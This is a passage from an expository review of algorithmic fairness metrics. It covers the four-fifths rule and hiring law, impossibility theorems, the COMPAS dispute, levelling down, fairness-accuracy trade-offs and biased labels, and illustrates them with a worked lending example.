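The threshold has other technical weaknesses, which Raghavan and Kim illustrate with hiring figures. If an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, with women at a disadvantage. Hiring one more woman and one fewer man would give the same ratio, with men at a disadvantage. The threshold is also harder for selective employers to meet. Hiring 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants gives a ratio of 0.75, which fails, while hiring 90% and 73% gives 0.81, which passes despite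 a gap of 17 percentage points.

Watkins and Chen are more worried that a firm treating 0.8 as proof of compliance has less reason to pay for the slow work of finding out why its selection rates differ. They want researchers to stop calling the ratio "disparate impact". They mostly acknowledge the gaps in their case. They have no data on how toolkits with the threshold affect people, and they cannot show that the 2015 paper led to the toolkits' defaults. Feldman and others had also said that they used four-fifths only for notational convenience.

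A mitigation study has one model and all the data, so its authors can report the ratio itself and how uncertain it is. A threshold adds little to that, and makes a change from 0.79 to 0.81 look more important than one from 0.5 to 0.7. A common threshold is simple to calculate and known in advance, so authors cannot decide afterwards how much improvement counts as success. These are advantages for an agency with thousands of cases and few statisticians.

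### Laws that name a metric

New York City's Local Law 144 determines which metric employers' bias audits use. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers using automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates. The audits report impact ratios, meaning each group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.56 and still comply.

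At least one researcher has cited the law as a reason for choosing metrics. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) used hiring data to test eight tools that build models automatically. The metrics include demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, and Narayanan defends the set partly on the ground that it covers those in Local Law 144. That law applies to hiring, the decision under study, and the thesis also uses metrics that are not in the law.

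It is hard to tell whether the law has improved hiring, because the city has barely enforced it. The New York State Comptroller audited enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city's agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Published ratios may therefore overrepresent employers willing to publish them. The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

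Federal policy has turned against disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind the ratio. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to repeal their disparate-impact regulations, and the Justice Department repealed its own without public comment, according to *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a paper by The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition that opposes the change. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the opinion would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* has since reported that the commission is close to withdrawing its decades-old hiring guidelines, probably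 the ones from 1978, and that the proposal is under review at the White House.

Prevue HR's *Adverse Impact and the Four-Fifths Rule*, a guide from a hiring-software vendor, says that disparate impact remains part of Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, and that individuals can still sue. States are also adding their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice of its use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). American employers therefore still have reasons to calculate selection rates. But US hiring guidance was already a poor justification for a paper to apply a 0.8 threshold to German loan data before 2025, and it is weaker now.

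### Is convention good enough?

Reporting the customary metrics makes studies comparable and leaves authors less freedom to pick a flattering one. Custom can also help in industry. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their selection rates, so a routine check on those rates gives firms a reason to look for a model that treats groups more equally with little or no loss of accuracy.

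Chen and colleagues argue that statistical parity can test a mitigation method even where unequal selection rates may be legitimate. On this view, a benchmark dataset is used to test whether the method can equalise selection rates when required. Nobody will use the German Credit data to decide real loans, so it matters little whether equal approval rates would be right for those applicants.

The argument works for a method that aims at equal selection rates, provided that the authors claim only that it achieves them. It doesn't support the usual conclusion that the method made the model fairer, because that depends on whether the original gap was unfair. It can also be misleading about methods with other aims. A method that achieved equalized odds for the lender by giving group B the same error rates as group A would still leave the −12 points that come from B's lower base rate. A cruder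 method that closed the gap by approving randomly chosen applicants from group B would score better.

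## Why closing one gap can widen another

Suppose the invented lender tries two versions of bias mitigation. Version 1 equalises selection rates, so that 400 people in each group get a loan. Version 2 keeps group A's decisions unchanged and approves more people in group B until the true positive rate is 80% in both groups.

| | Original | Version 1: equal selection rates | Version 2: equal true positive rates |
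|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A (of whom repay) | 500 (400) | 400 (350) | 500 (400) |
| Approved in B (of whom repay) | 280 (210) | 400 (255) | 360 (240) |
| Statistical parity difference | −22 points | 0 | −14 points |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.56 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −10 points | +15 points | 0 |
| False positive rate gap | −10 points | +10.7 points | −2.9 points |
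| Precision gap | −5 points | −23.8 points | −13.3 points |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 80.5% | 81% |

Each version closes the gap it was designed to close, but both widen the precision gap. Version 1 also turns a 10-point gap against B's repayers into a 15-point gap against A's, and version 2 still fails the four-fifths rule. A paper that reported only the statistical parity difference for version 1, or only the equal opportunity difference for version 2, could claim that the bias was gone. Accuracy would hardly help a reader choose between the two versions because it is so similar for both.

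All of this comes from the applicants whose decisions change. Version 1 refuses 100 people in A whom the original model approved, 50 of whom would repay, and approves 120 people in B whom it refused, 45 of whom would repay. Version 2 approves 80 people in B whom the original model refused, 30 of whom would repay. In both versions, the new borrowers in B repay 37.5% of the time, half the rate of B's existing borrowers, so B's precision falls.

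In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove that different fairness conditions generally call for different decisions. They consider judges deciding whom to detain before trial, and weigh the violent crime that detention prevents against its costs. Without a fairness condition, the best rule detains everyone whose risk exceeds a single threshold. If either detention rates or false positive rates have to be equal across groups, the best rule uses a separate threshold for each group, and the thresholds depend on which rate is equalized.

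A single threshold applies the same standard to everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues count this as a form of equality in itself, although they find that it can produce stark racial disparities. Version 1 drops that common standard by refusing people in A whose average chance of repaying is 50% while approving people in B whose average chance is 37.5%.

### Selection rates against error rates

The identity that Rivas and Frank prove splits the selection rate gap into three parts. Under equalized odds, the two parts that come from gaps in the true and false positive rates are zero, which leaves:

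selection rate gap = base rate gap × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The lender can satisfy equalized odds by using version 1's decisions for A and the original decisions for B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, and overall accuracy stays at 82%, but nobody in B gains a loan. The selection rates still differ by 12 points, 40% in A and 28% in B, because B has a lower base rate.

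If a lending model has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in two groups, it approves both groups at the same rate only if their base rates of repayment are equal or the model approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as a lottery would. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) derives this result and illustrates it with an imaginary bank that preselects mortgage applications. There, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. A model with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones.

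Statistical parity can hold alongside equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates, the two halves of equalized odds. The imaginary bank could preselect 30% of each group and keep both true positive rates at 70%, but its false positive rate would then be 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones. Starting from version 2, the invented lender could also equalize selection rates and true positive rates by approving another 140 people in B, all of whom would default. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 50% and a true positive rate of 80%, but no additional repayers would get loans.

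Bargh and colleagues focus mainly on audits that have no outcome data. They note that the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing selection rates and doesn't explicitly mention false positive or false negative rates. Comparing selection rates doesn't show whether error rates are equal, because either can differ between groups when the other doesn't. They advise finding out, or at least estimating, whether base rates differ before interpreting the result.

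### Precision against error rates

Chouldechova gives the corresponding equation for precision:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

The formula follows from counting the approved applicants. The base rate and the true positive rate determine how many repayers the lender approves, and precision then determines how many defaulters it approves. Dividing those defaulters by all the defaulters in the group gives the false positive rate. For group B in the original model, 0.3/0.7 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.7 is 10%, as expected.

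If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can match only if the base rates do. If the lender gave B the 80% precision and 80% true positive rate that A has in the original model, B's false positive rate would have to be 8.6%, compared with 20% in A. Equalized odds would instead widen the gap in precision. If both groups had a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, precision would be 87.5% in A and 75% in B, a gap of 12.5 points compared with 5 in the original model.

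The equation allows one exception besides equal base rates, which is 100% precision in both groups. Both false positive rates are then zero, and the true positive rates can be equal at any level. A lender that approved 80% of the repayers in each group and no defaulters would satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They set three conditions:

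- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who receive a given score, the share with the positive outcome equals the score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people with the negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction. The lender's figures show why. Under calibration, a group's scores add up to the number of people in it who repay, which is 500 in A and 300 in B. Let *x* be the average score of defaulters and *y* the average score of repayers. The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so:

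500*x* + 500*y* = 500 (group A)

700*x* + 300*y* = 300 (group B)

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would describe the same line and have many solutions. An imperfect model could then meet the conditions, for example by giving everyone the same score, but equal base rates do not guarantee that it would.

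The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it also covers a loan officer's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also remark that, when base rates differ, groups can't have equal average scores if the scores are calibrated or if they meet both balance conditions. The first claim is right, since a calibrated group's average score is its base rate. The second has an exception in the lottery, where repayers and defaulters have the same average score, so the whole groups do too, whatever their base rates.

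### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known case of this conflict began in 2016, when the investigative news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters matched scores from Broward County, Florida, with later criminal records. They analysed errors for 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, treating a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. A false positive is therefore someone with such a score who did not reoffend according to the records. The figures below are for the two largest groups, with base rates calculated from ProPublica's counts.

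| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of recorded reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the middle two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold the tool, replied that it was fair because, when it predicted that a defendant would reoffend, it was right about equally often for both groups. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores and others also rejected ProPublica's conclusion, arguing that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it.

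Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova's equation shows that when two groups have base rates of 51% and 39%, a score that is equally precise for both cannot also give them the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that four research groups working separately reached the same conclusion.

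The equation also helps show how much of the disparity comes from the base rates. If precision and true positive rates had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9 because Black defendants also had a higher true positive rate (72% against 52%), though slightly higher precision for them partly offset its effect. The courts could have avoided even the 1.6 ratio by giving up equal precision.

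Northpointe accused ProPublica of neglecting the base rates, which the reporters denied. They had reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score after adjustment for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, earlier crimes and the seriousness of the charge. Differences in criminal history therefore explain part of the gap in false positive rates, but not all of it.

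The two sides were asking about different people. Precision matters to a judge who wants to know what a high score means. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score meant different risks in different groups, a judge would have a reason to treat people with that score differently by race. The false positive rate matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway. ProPublica quoted a person who made much the same distinction, saying that the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

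The share of low-scoring defendants who reoffended is easy to confuse with the share of reoffenders who had low scores. By ProPublica's own counts, 29% of low-scoring white defendants reoffended, compared with 35% of low-scoring Black defendants. But ProPublica wrote in a follow-up article that white defendants with low scores were far more likely than Black defendants with similar scores to be charged with new offences. The 48% and 28% in the table are the shares of white and Black reoffenders who had low scores.

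According to Chouldechova, equalising the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would mean raising the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%, a large loss of accuracy. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group. ProPublica's follow-up describes an attempt at this with the Broward data. Chouldechova changed the interpretation of the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, widening the gap from 4 points to 10.

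The figures are somewhat uncertain. ProPublica found scores matched to the wrong criminal record in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a more important error in the data on reoffending within two years. Chouldechova adds that the records show who was caught rather than who offended. In the US crime statistics she cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the gap in recorded base rates comes from policing, and the calculated error rates are wrong too. The equation still holds for recorded outcomes, but these may not reflect actual reoffending.

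### How much difference a tolerance makes

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few people would demand of a real model. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model can nearly meet their conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. But *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) shows that "nearly" allows considerable leeway.

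Bell and colleagues ask which combinations of error rates are possible when the groups may differ by a few points on each metric. For false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy, they derive a formula. If *t* is the tolerance and *d* is the base rate gap, the share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that leave room for a fair model is:

4*t*/*d* − 4*t*²/*d*²

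One of their illustrations uses base rates of 30% and 50%, the same as the lender's. With a tolerance of 5 points, the share is 75%. If the base rates differed by 10 points instead of 20, it would be 100%. These shares are less impressive than they look, because most of the possible pairs belong to models that nobody would use.

Precision is harder to satisfy than accuracy, and Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for it. Instead, they used a computer to count the combinations in steps of one percentage point. With a 5-point tolerance, they found many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart, especially when both were near 50%. Higher precision allowed more combinations.

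They then looked for real examples in five datasets, which gave 32 combinations of a prediction task and a protected attribute. For each combination, an optimisation program searched for a set of people to select that kept the gaps in false positive rate, false negative rate and precision within a small tolerance, without reducing precision. It failed completely in only three combinations. One involved a German exam in Ukraine, where 27% of rural students and 9% of urban students were in the positive class. A travel-time task had a slightly larger gap in base rates between racial groups, but the rates were closer to 50%, and the program found solutions whenever it selected between 5% and 55% of people. Some other combinations had solutions only in a narrow range. For diabetes risk, where the base rates of men and women were 45 percentage points apart, the program succeeded only when it selected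 5% to 10% of patients.

The program used everyone's true outcome to choose whom to select, but a lender never knows those outcomes when deciding. The experiment therefore shows that suitable decisions exist, but it doesn't show that a model could learn to make them for new applicants. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave finding such a model to later work.

The choice of tolerance also matters. A tolerance of 5 percentage points accepts false positive rates of 2% and 7%, even though people in the second group are three and a half times as likely to suffer the error. Bell and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance in advance, in consultation with affected people and domain experts. They also show that dividing the population more finely, such as by race and sex instead of race alone, usually widens the largest gap in base rates, which leaves less room to satisfy several fairness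 metrics at once.

### What a better model can change

The lender's original 10-point gaps in true and false positive rates disappeared once A's decisions came from version 1, with no loss of overall accuracy. Those gaps were therefore not due to an impossibility result. Where base rates differ, a better model affects the remaining conflicts in different ways.

| Conditions | Can both hold exactly when base rates differ? | As predictions improve |
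|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity and equalized odds | Only if the model selects both outcomes at the same rate | The conflict grows |
| Statistical parity and predictive parity | Yes, but true positive rates must differ | The conflict with equal opportunity remains |
| Predictive parity and equalized odds | Only if there are no false positives | The conflict shrinks |
| Calibration and both balance conditions | Only with perfect prediction | The conflict shrinks |

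We can check the second row with the lender. If it approved 300 people in each group and 240 in each group repaid, selection rates and precision would both be equal. But those 240 would be 80% of the people in B who would repay and only 48% of those in A.

For the other rows, suppose the lender keeps A's decisions from version 1 and finds better information about applicants in B, such as records of rent payments. It can now approve the same 210 repayers in B with 42 defaulters instead of 70. The true positive rate is 70% in both groups, the false positive rate is 10% in A and 6% in B, and precision is 87.5% in A and 83.3% in B. All three gaps are within 5 points, which was impossible with the old model's decisions for B.

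The selection rate gap has widened from −12 points to −14.8 because the lender is approving fewer people in group B who would default. If predictions kept improving for both groups, the gap would approach −20 points, the difference in base rates. A study that used statistical parity difference to judge the new model would conclude that better information about group B had made the lender less fair to that group.

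## What a smaller gap does not show: accuracy and each group's error rates

A gap is the difference between two rates, so it can shrink because the lower rate rises or because the higher one falls. In version 3 of the lender's mitigation, the higher rate falls because the lender cuts A's approvals from 500 to 400, as in version 1, and leaves B's decisions unchanged. As described earlier, this combination satisfies equalized odds without lowering overall accuracy. Neither measure shows that 50 people in A who would have repaid lose their loans and that nobody in B gains one.

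Philosophers call this *levelling down*, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while the other group gains nothing. Accuracy doesn't reveal it, because half of the 100 people the lender now refuses would have defaulted, so the new refusals correct as many mistakes as they add. Version 2, which gave loans to 30 more repayers in B and took none from A, also brought the equal opportunity difference to zero, but its accuracy was lower, at 81%. A study that ranked the two versions by these metrics would rank version 3 higher.

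A model that gives everyone the same decision closes even more gaps.

| | Original | Version 3 | Approve everyone | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A (of whom repay) | 500 (400) | 400 (350) | 1,000 (500) | 0 |
| Approved in B (of whom repay) | 280 (210) | 280 (210) | 1,000 (300) | 0 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80%, 70% | 70%, 70% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 20%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
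| Statistical parity difference | −22 points | −12 points | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −10 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average odds difference | −10 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate difference | −4 points | −4 points | +20 points | −20 points |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 82% | 40% | 60% |

The three fairness metrics that software engineering studies report most often are all zero for a lender that refuses every applicant. Its accuracy of 60% is low enough to reveal the problem, but only because repayers are fairly common in this example. In the Bank Marketing data, where one label is far more common than the other, a model that always predicts the more common label could easily have an accuracy that looks good.

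Real tools can look fair for a similar reason. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé-screening tools, points out that auditors often assume the tool is competent. A tool that can't tell strong candidates from weak ones may treat all groups alike without being fair to any of them.

### Who gains and who loses in practice

*Software Fairness Dilemma* tested whether mitigation methods behave like version 3. It applied eight methods to predictions of income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs, using five datasets and four types of model. This gave 32 tasks with one protected attribute and 12 with two. The study ran each method 20 times on each task and counted only statistically significant changes. The table covers the 256 combinations of a method with a single-attribute task.

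| Rate | Privileged group: fell / rose | Unprivileged group: fell / rose |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 133 / 19 | 8 / 164 |
| True positive rate | 130 / 19 | 11 / 142 |
| False positive rate | 117 / 17 | 7 / 156 |

Most methods therefore did not level down in the sense of version 3. The unprivileged group usually gained, and the privileged group lost in about half the cases. With reweighing, for example, the average true positive rate fell from 70.4% to 64.6% for the privileged group and rose from 60.5% to 66.1% for the unprivileged group.

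The paper's description of this as a zero-sum trade-off is slightly too strong. Adversarial debiasing lowered the privileged group's selection rate by 2.6 points on average and raised the other group's by only 0.6. MirrorFair, the newest method and the state of the art according to the paper, increased the total share of favourable decisions by 2.3 points, so one group's gains were not all matched by the other's losses.

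The paper also counts a higher false positive rate as a benefit, because it means more people get the favourable decision. That is doubtful in lending, where a false positive is a loan the borrower fails to repay. Hardt and colleagues' equalized odds post-processing raised the unprivileged group's true positive rate by 2.5 points on average, but raised its false positive rate by 5.7 points.

Earlier research on images and text had found results closer to version 3. In a study by Zietlow and others, which the paper cites, bias mitigation methods for computer vision reduced performance for every group, and most for the privileged one. A possible explanation is that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly, so a fairness condition that holds in training may not carry over to new images. The tabular data models still made errors on 9% of their training examples, and the effects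 on each group were similar in training and testing.

The paper then evaluates a variant called MirrorFairU, which applies MirrorFair to the unprivileged group and keeps the original predictions for everyone else. The unprivileged group's true positive rate did not differ significantly from its rate under full MirrorFair in 31 of 32 tasks. The privileged group's true positive rate was higher than under full MirrorFair in 16 tasks and lower in one. The two methods tied on accuracy in 28 tasks, and each did better in two.

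But MirrorFairU scored worse on the fairness metrics. Its statistical parity difference was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one, and its average odds difference was larger in 12 and smaller in one. Researchers who reported only gaps would choose full MirrorFair, even though the unprivileged group gains nothing from the extra reduction. However, MirrorFairU requires about one additional favourable decision for every 100 people.

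The paper's simplest baseline raises only the unprivileged group's selection rate, by lowering that group's threshold until the selection rates match. It had a smaller statistical parity difference than MirrorFair in 19 tasks, but a larger equal opportunity difference in 21 and lower accuracy in 24.

### The argument against levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" more broadly, to include any loss to the better-off group that isn't necessary for the other group's gain, even if the other group gains from the same method. By that definition, much of the privileged groups' loss under full MirrorFair was levelling down, since MirrorFairU helped the unprivileged groups about as much without it.

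Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can first reclassify the Black patients it is least sure about from low risk to high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Once the hospital can accept no more false alarms, the only way to close the remaining gap is to reclassify some white patients from high risk to low risk. This improves the fairness metric, but more cancers go untreated and no Black patient is better off.

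This can happen without anyone intending it, because a fairness condition such as equal true positive rates does not specify what the rate should be, and developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets it. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain some of these. In the loan example, refusing A's 100 most doubtful applicants does not reduce accuracy, because half of them would default. Approving more people in B does reduce it, because only 37.5% of the next applicants there would repay.

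Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from Fairlearn and AIF360, and both times the disadvantaged group's rate rose while the advantaged group's fell. They object that researchers usually report only the difference between the two rates, so readers cannot tell who was helped and who was harmed.

The moral objection is that equality of this kind benefits nobody. Only a strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake whatever happens to people's welfare, would count version 3 as an improvement. Most egalitarians also care how well off people are. Levelling down can also be insulting. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. Black and white residents then had equal access to pools, but nobody could think that the city had treated Black residents as equals. (The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.)

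Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate for every group. On the Adult data, they raised women's selection rate to the men's level without changing decisions about men. This reduced accuracy more than the usual way of equalising the rates. A lower minimum for women reduced accuracy less but left a gap between women's and men's rates. These results are for the training data, so they don't show how well the approach would work on new people.

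*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) starts from the related idea that no group's risk should be higher after mitigation than before. Applying this rule also requires choosing a metric. Version 3 passes if "risk" means the share of wrong decisions, because the lender is still wrong about 20% of group A. It fails if "risk" means the share of repayers the lender refuses, which rises from 20% to 30%.

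### When places are limited

One objection to a rule against making anyone worse off is that redistribution is often the goal. If a university has 500 places, admitting more people from one group means admitting fewer from another, so the rule would protect whatever advantage the second group already had.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified. In US college sport, men's teams have historically received far more money than women's. Few colleges could afford to fund every team at the level of the best-funded men's teams, so equality requires some cuts. Levelling down can also be a legitimate protest, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Both justifications rest on a purpose beyond equal numbers, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness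 research rarely states one. A classifier usually has no information about how much there is to share out, so it can take loans from one group without giving them to the other.

In the loan example, suppose the lender has money for exactly 780 loans, the number it makes now. If it moves 40 of them from A's most doubtful applicants to B's best refused ones, at the repayment rates above, 20 repayers in A lose a loan and 15 in B gain one. The true positive rates become 76% and 75%. People can disagree about whether that exchange is good, but it does give loans to applicants in B, whereas Version 3 cuts 100 loans and gives none of them to B.

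Holding the total fixed can prevent a gap from being closed only by making the better-off group worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations of an advertising platform that had to show high-stakes ads equally to different groups. In some conditions, the platform did best by showing fewer of these ads to the better-off group, and no group benefited. When the platform also had to keep the total number of showings the same as before, it no longer did this, and the burden fell on the platform instead of its users.

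Something similar seems to have happened at Meta, which changed how it delivers certain ads as part of a legal settlement. Meta can meet the settlement's metrics by showing the ads to fewer people. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system improved those metrics but also made the ads more expensive for advertisers, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

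### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether reducing a gap makes a model less accurate, partly because they measure both things differently.

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied four programmes that can help only a limited number of people or projects. A county in Kansas was choosing 500 people for mental health outreach meant to keep them out of jail. The city of San Jose was deciding which apartment buildings to inspect, and El Salvador's education ministry was looking for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out. The fourth case used public data from a site where teachers raise money for classroom supplies.

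Rodolfa and colleagues measured fairness as the ratio of the groups' true positive rates, which shows whether people who need help are equally likely to get it, and accuracy as precision among those selected. Before mitigation, the true positive rate in the Kansas data was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among Salvadoran students reached 250%. They set a separate threshold for each group using past data, kept the number of places fixed, and tested the result on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point.

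When the lender with 780 loans moved 40 of them from A to B, its precision fell only from 78.2% to 77.6%, because the people who lost loans were not much more likely to repay than those who gained them. The result is good news for programmes of this kind, but some people still lose out, because each person added to a list of fixed length replaces someone else.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked which method gives the most accuracy for a given amount of unfairness. They used plain accuracy and measured unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in true or false positive rate. They trained more than 11,000 models on six datasets. Five came from a US census survey, with people divided into two or four racial groups.

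According to Cruz and Hardt, earlier comparisons had two flaws. The methods started from models of different quality, and researchers usually required post-processing to close the gap completely while letting other methods leave some of it open. To correct for both, Cruz and Hardt took each mitigated model and set the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy regardless of fairness. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They then took the model with the best scores and adjusted its thresholds to allow gaps of various sizes.

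At every gap size, this simple approach matched or beat all the other methods. In three of the five census datasets, the best scores came from a model trained with a mitigation method. A method that seems to improve fairness without reducing accuracy may therefore just have produced a better model, which would have been even more accurate without the fairness condition.

According to Cruz and Hardt, meeting equalized odds exactly can keep every group except one below its best achievable accuracy, and may require random decisions for some people. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of five points removed the need for randomness.

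Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found a much larger loss of accuracy on similar census data. Choosing group thresholds for equalized odds reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Tomar used logistic regression, a simpler model than the best ones in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, and seems to have aimed at exact equality, which may explain part of the loss. The choice of performance metric explains another part, because balanced accuracy fell by only 5.7 points.

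| Study | Fairness measure | Performance measure | Cost of mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodolfa and colleagues | Ratio of true positive rates | Precision among a fixed number selected | No more than 1 point |
| Cruz and Hardt | Larger of the true and false positive rate gaps | Accuracy | Depends on the gap allowed; lowest with group thresholds |
| Tomar | Larger of the true and false positive rate gaps | Accuracy | 13.3 points |
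| Tomar | Same | Balanced accuracy | 5.7 points |

These results are compatible because the loss of accuracy can be very small when a programme has a fixed number of places and needs only similar true positive rates, and large when a model has to meet equalized odds exactly. A claim about whether fairness reduces accuracy means little unless it names both the fairness metric and the accuracy metric.

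### When the labels are biased

All of these losses in accuracy were calculated as if the labels were right. In the earlier example of mistaken records, the lender refused 100 people in B who would have repaid and recorded them as defaulters. Its true accuracy is therefore 77%, not the 82% calculated from its records. Suppose a mitigation method approves 50 of those 100 people. True accuracy rises to 79.5%, but a study using the lender's records would report a fall from 82% to 79.5%, because the records count the 50 as defaulters.

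Researchers can rarely check for this, because they don't know which labels are wrong. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) estimates it using an experiment in which economists sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés were comparable except for the applicant's age, so employers with no age bias would have called back each age group at the same rate. The actual employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

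Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict the callbacks, as a firm might do to automate its hiring. They measured fairness as the false positive rate for young applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive number means the model favours the young. An ordinary random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, scored +0.038. They then applied a common mitigation method, which deletes older applicants without a callback from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. The difference changed to −0.031, which suggests the model now slightly favoured older applicants.

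That figure relied on the employers' biased decisions as the true labels. Sariola and colleagues estimated which callbacks had depended on age and changed those labels in the test data until the two groups had equal callback rates. Against the repaired labels, the same mitigated model scored +0.042, so it still favoured the young. A neural network scored +0.095, which is the roughly 10% disparity reported in the paper's abstract. Repairing the training labels as well lowered the random forest's score to +0.017.

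The repaired labels are only estimates, since nobody knows how good the invented applicants would have been at the job. The procedure as printed also picks the older applicants for whom age seems to have mattered least, which is the opposite of the stated aim and may be a misprint. Whatever the exact figures, a model that copies employers' prejudice will match their decisions better, so it will look more accurate. The two models in the study were about 78% accurate, while a model that rejected everyone would have scored 84% on the same labels.

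### Harm to smaller groups

A group's average rate can also hide differences within the group. In version 3, 70% of repayers in both A and B get a loan. If half of B's 300 repayers are men and half are women, the lender might be approving 135 of the men (90%) and 75 of the women (50%). The equal opportunity difference between A and B would still be zero.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes a similar problem in a real hiring system at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but they hid substantial disparities. The researchers audited seven stages of the process, including decisions by staff and employers, and concluded that assessing the model alone can be insufficient.

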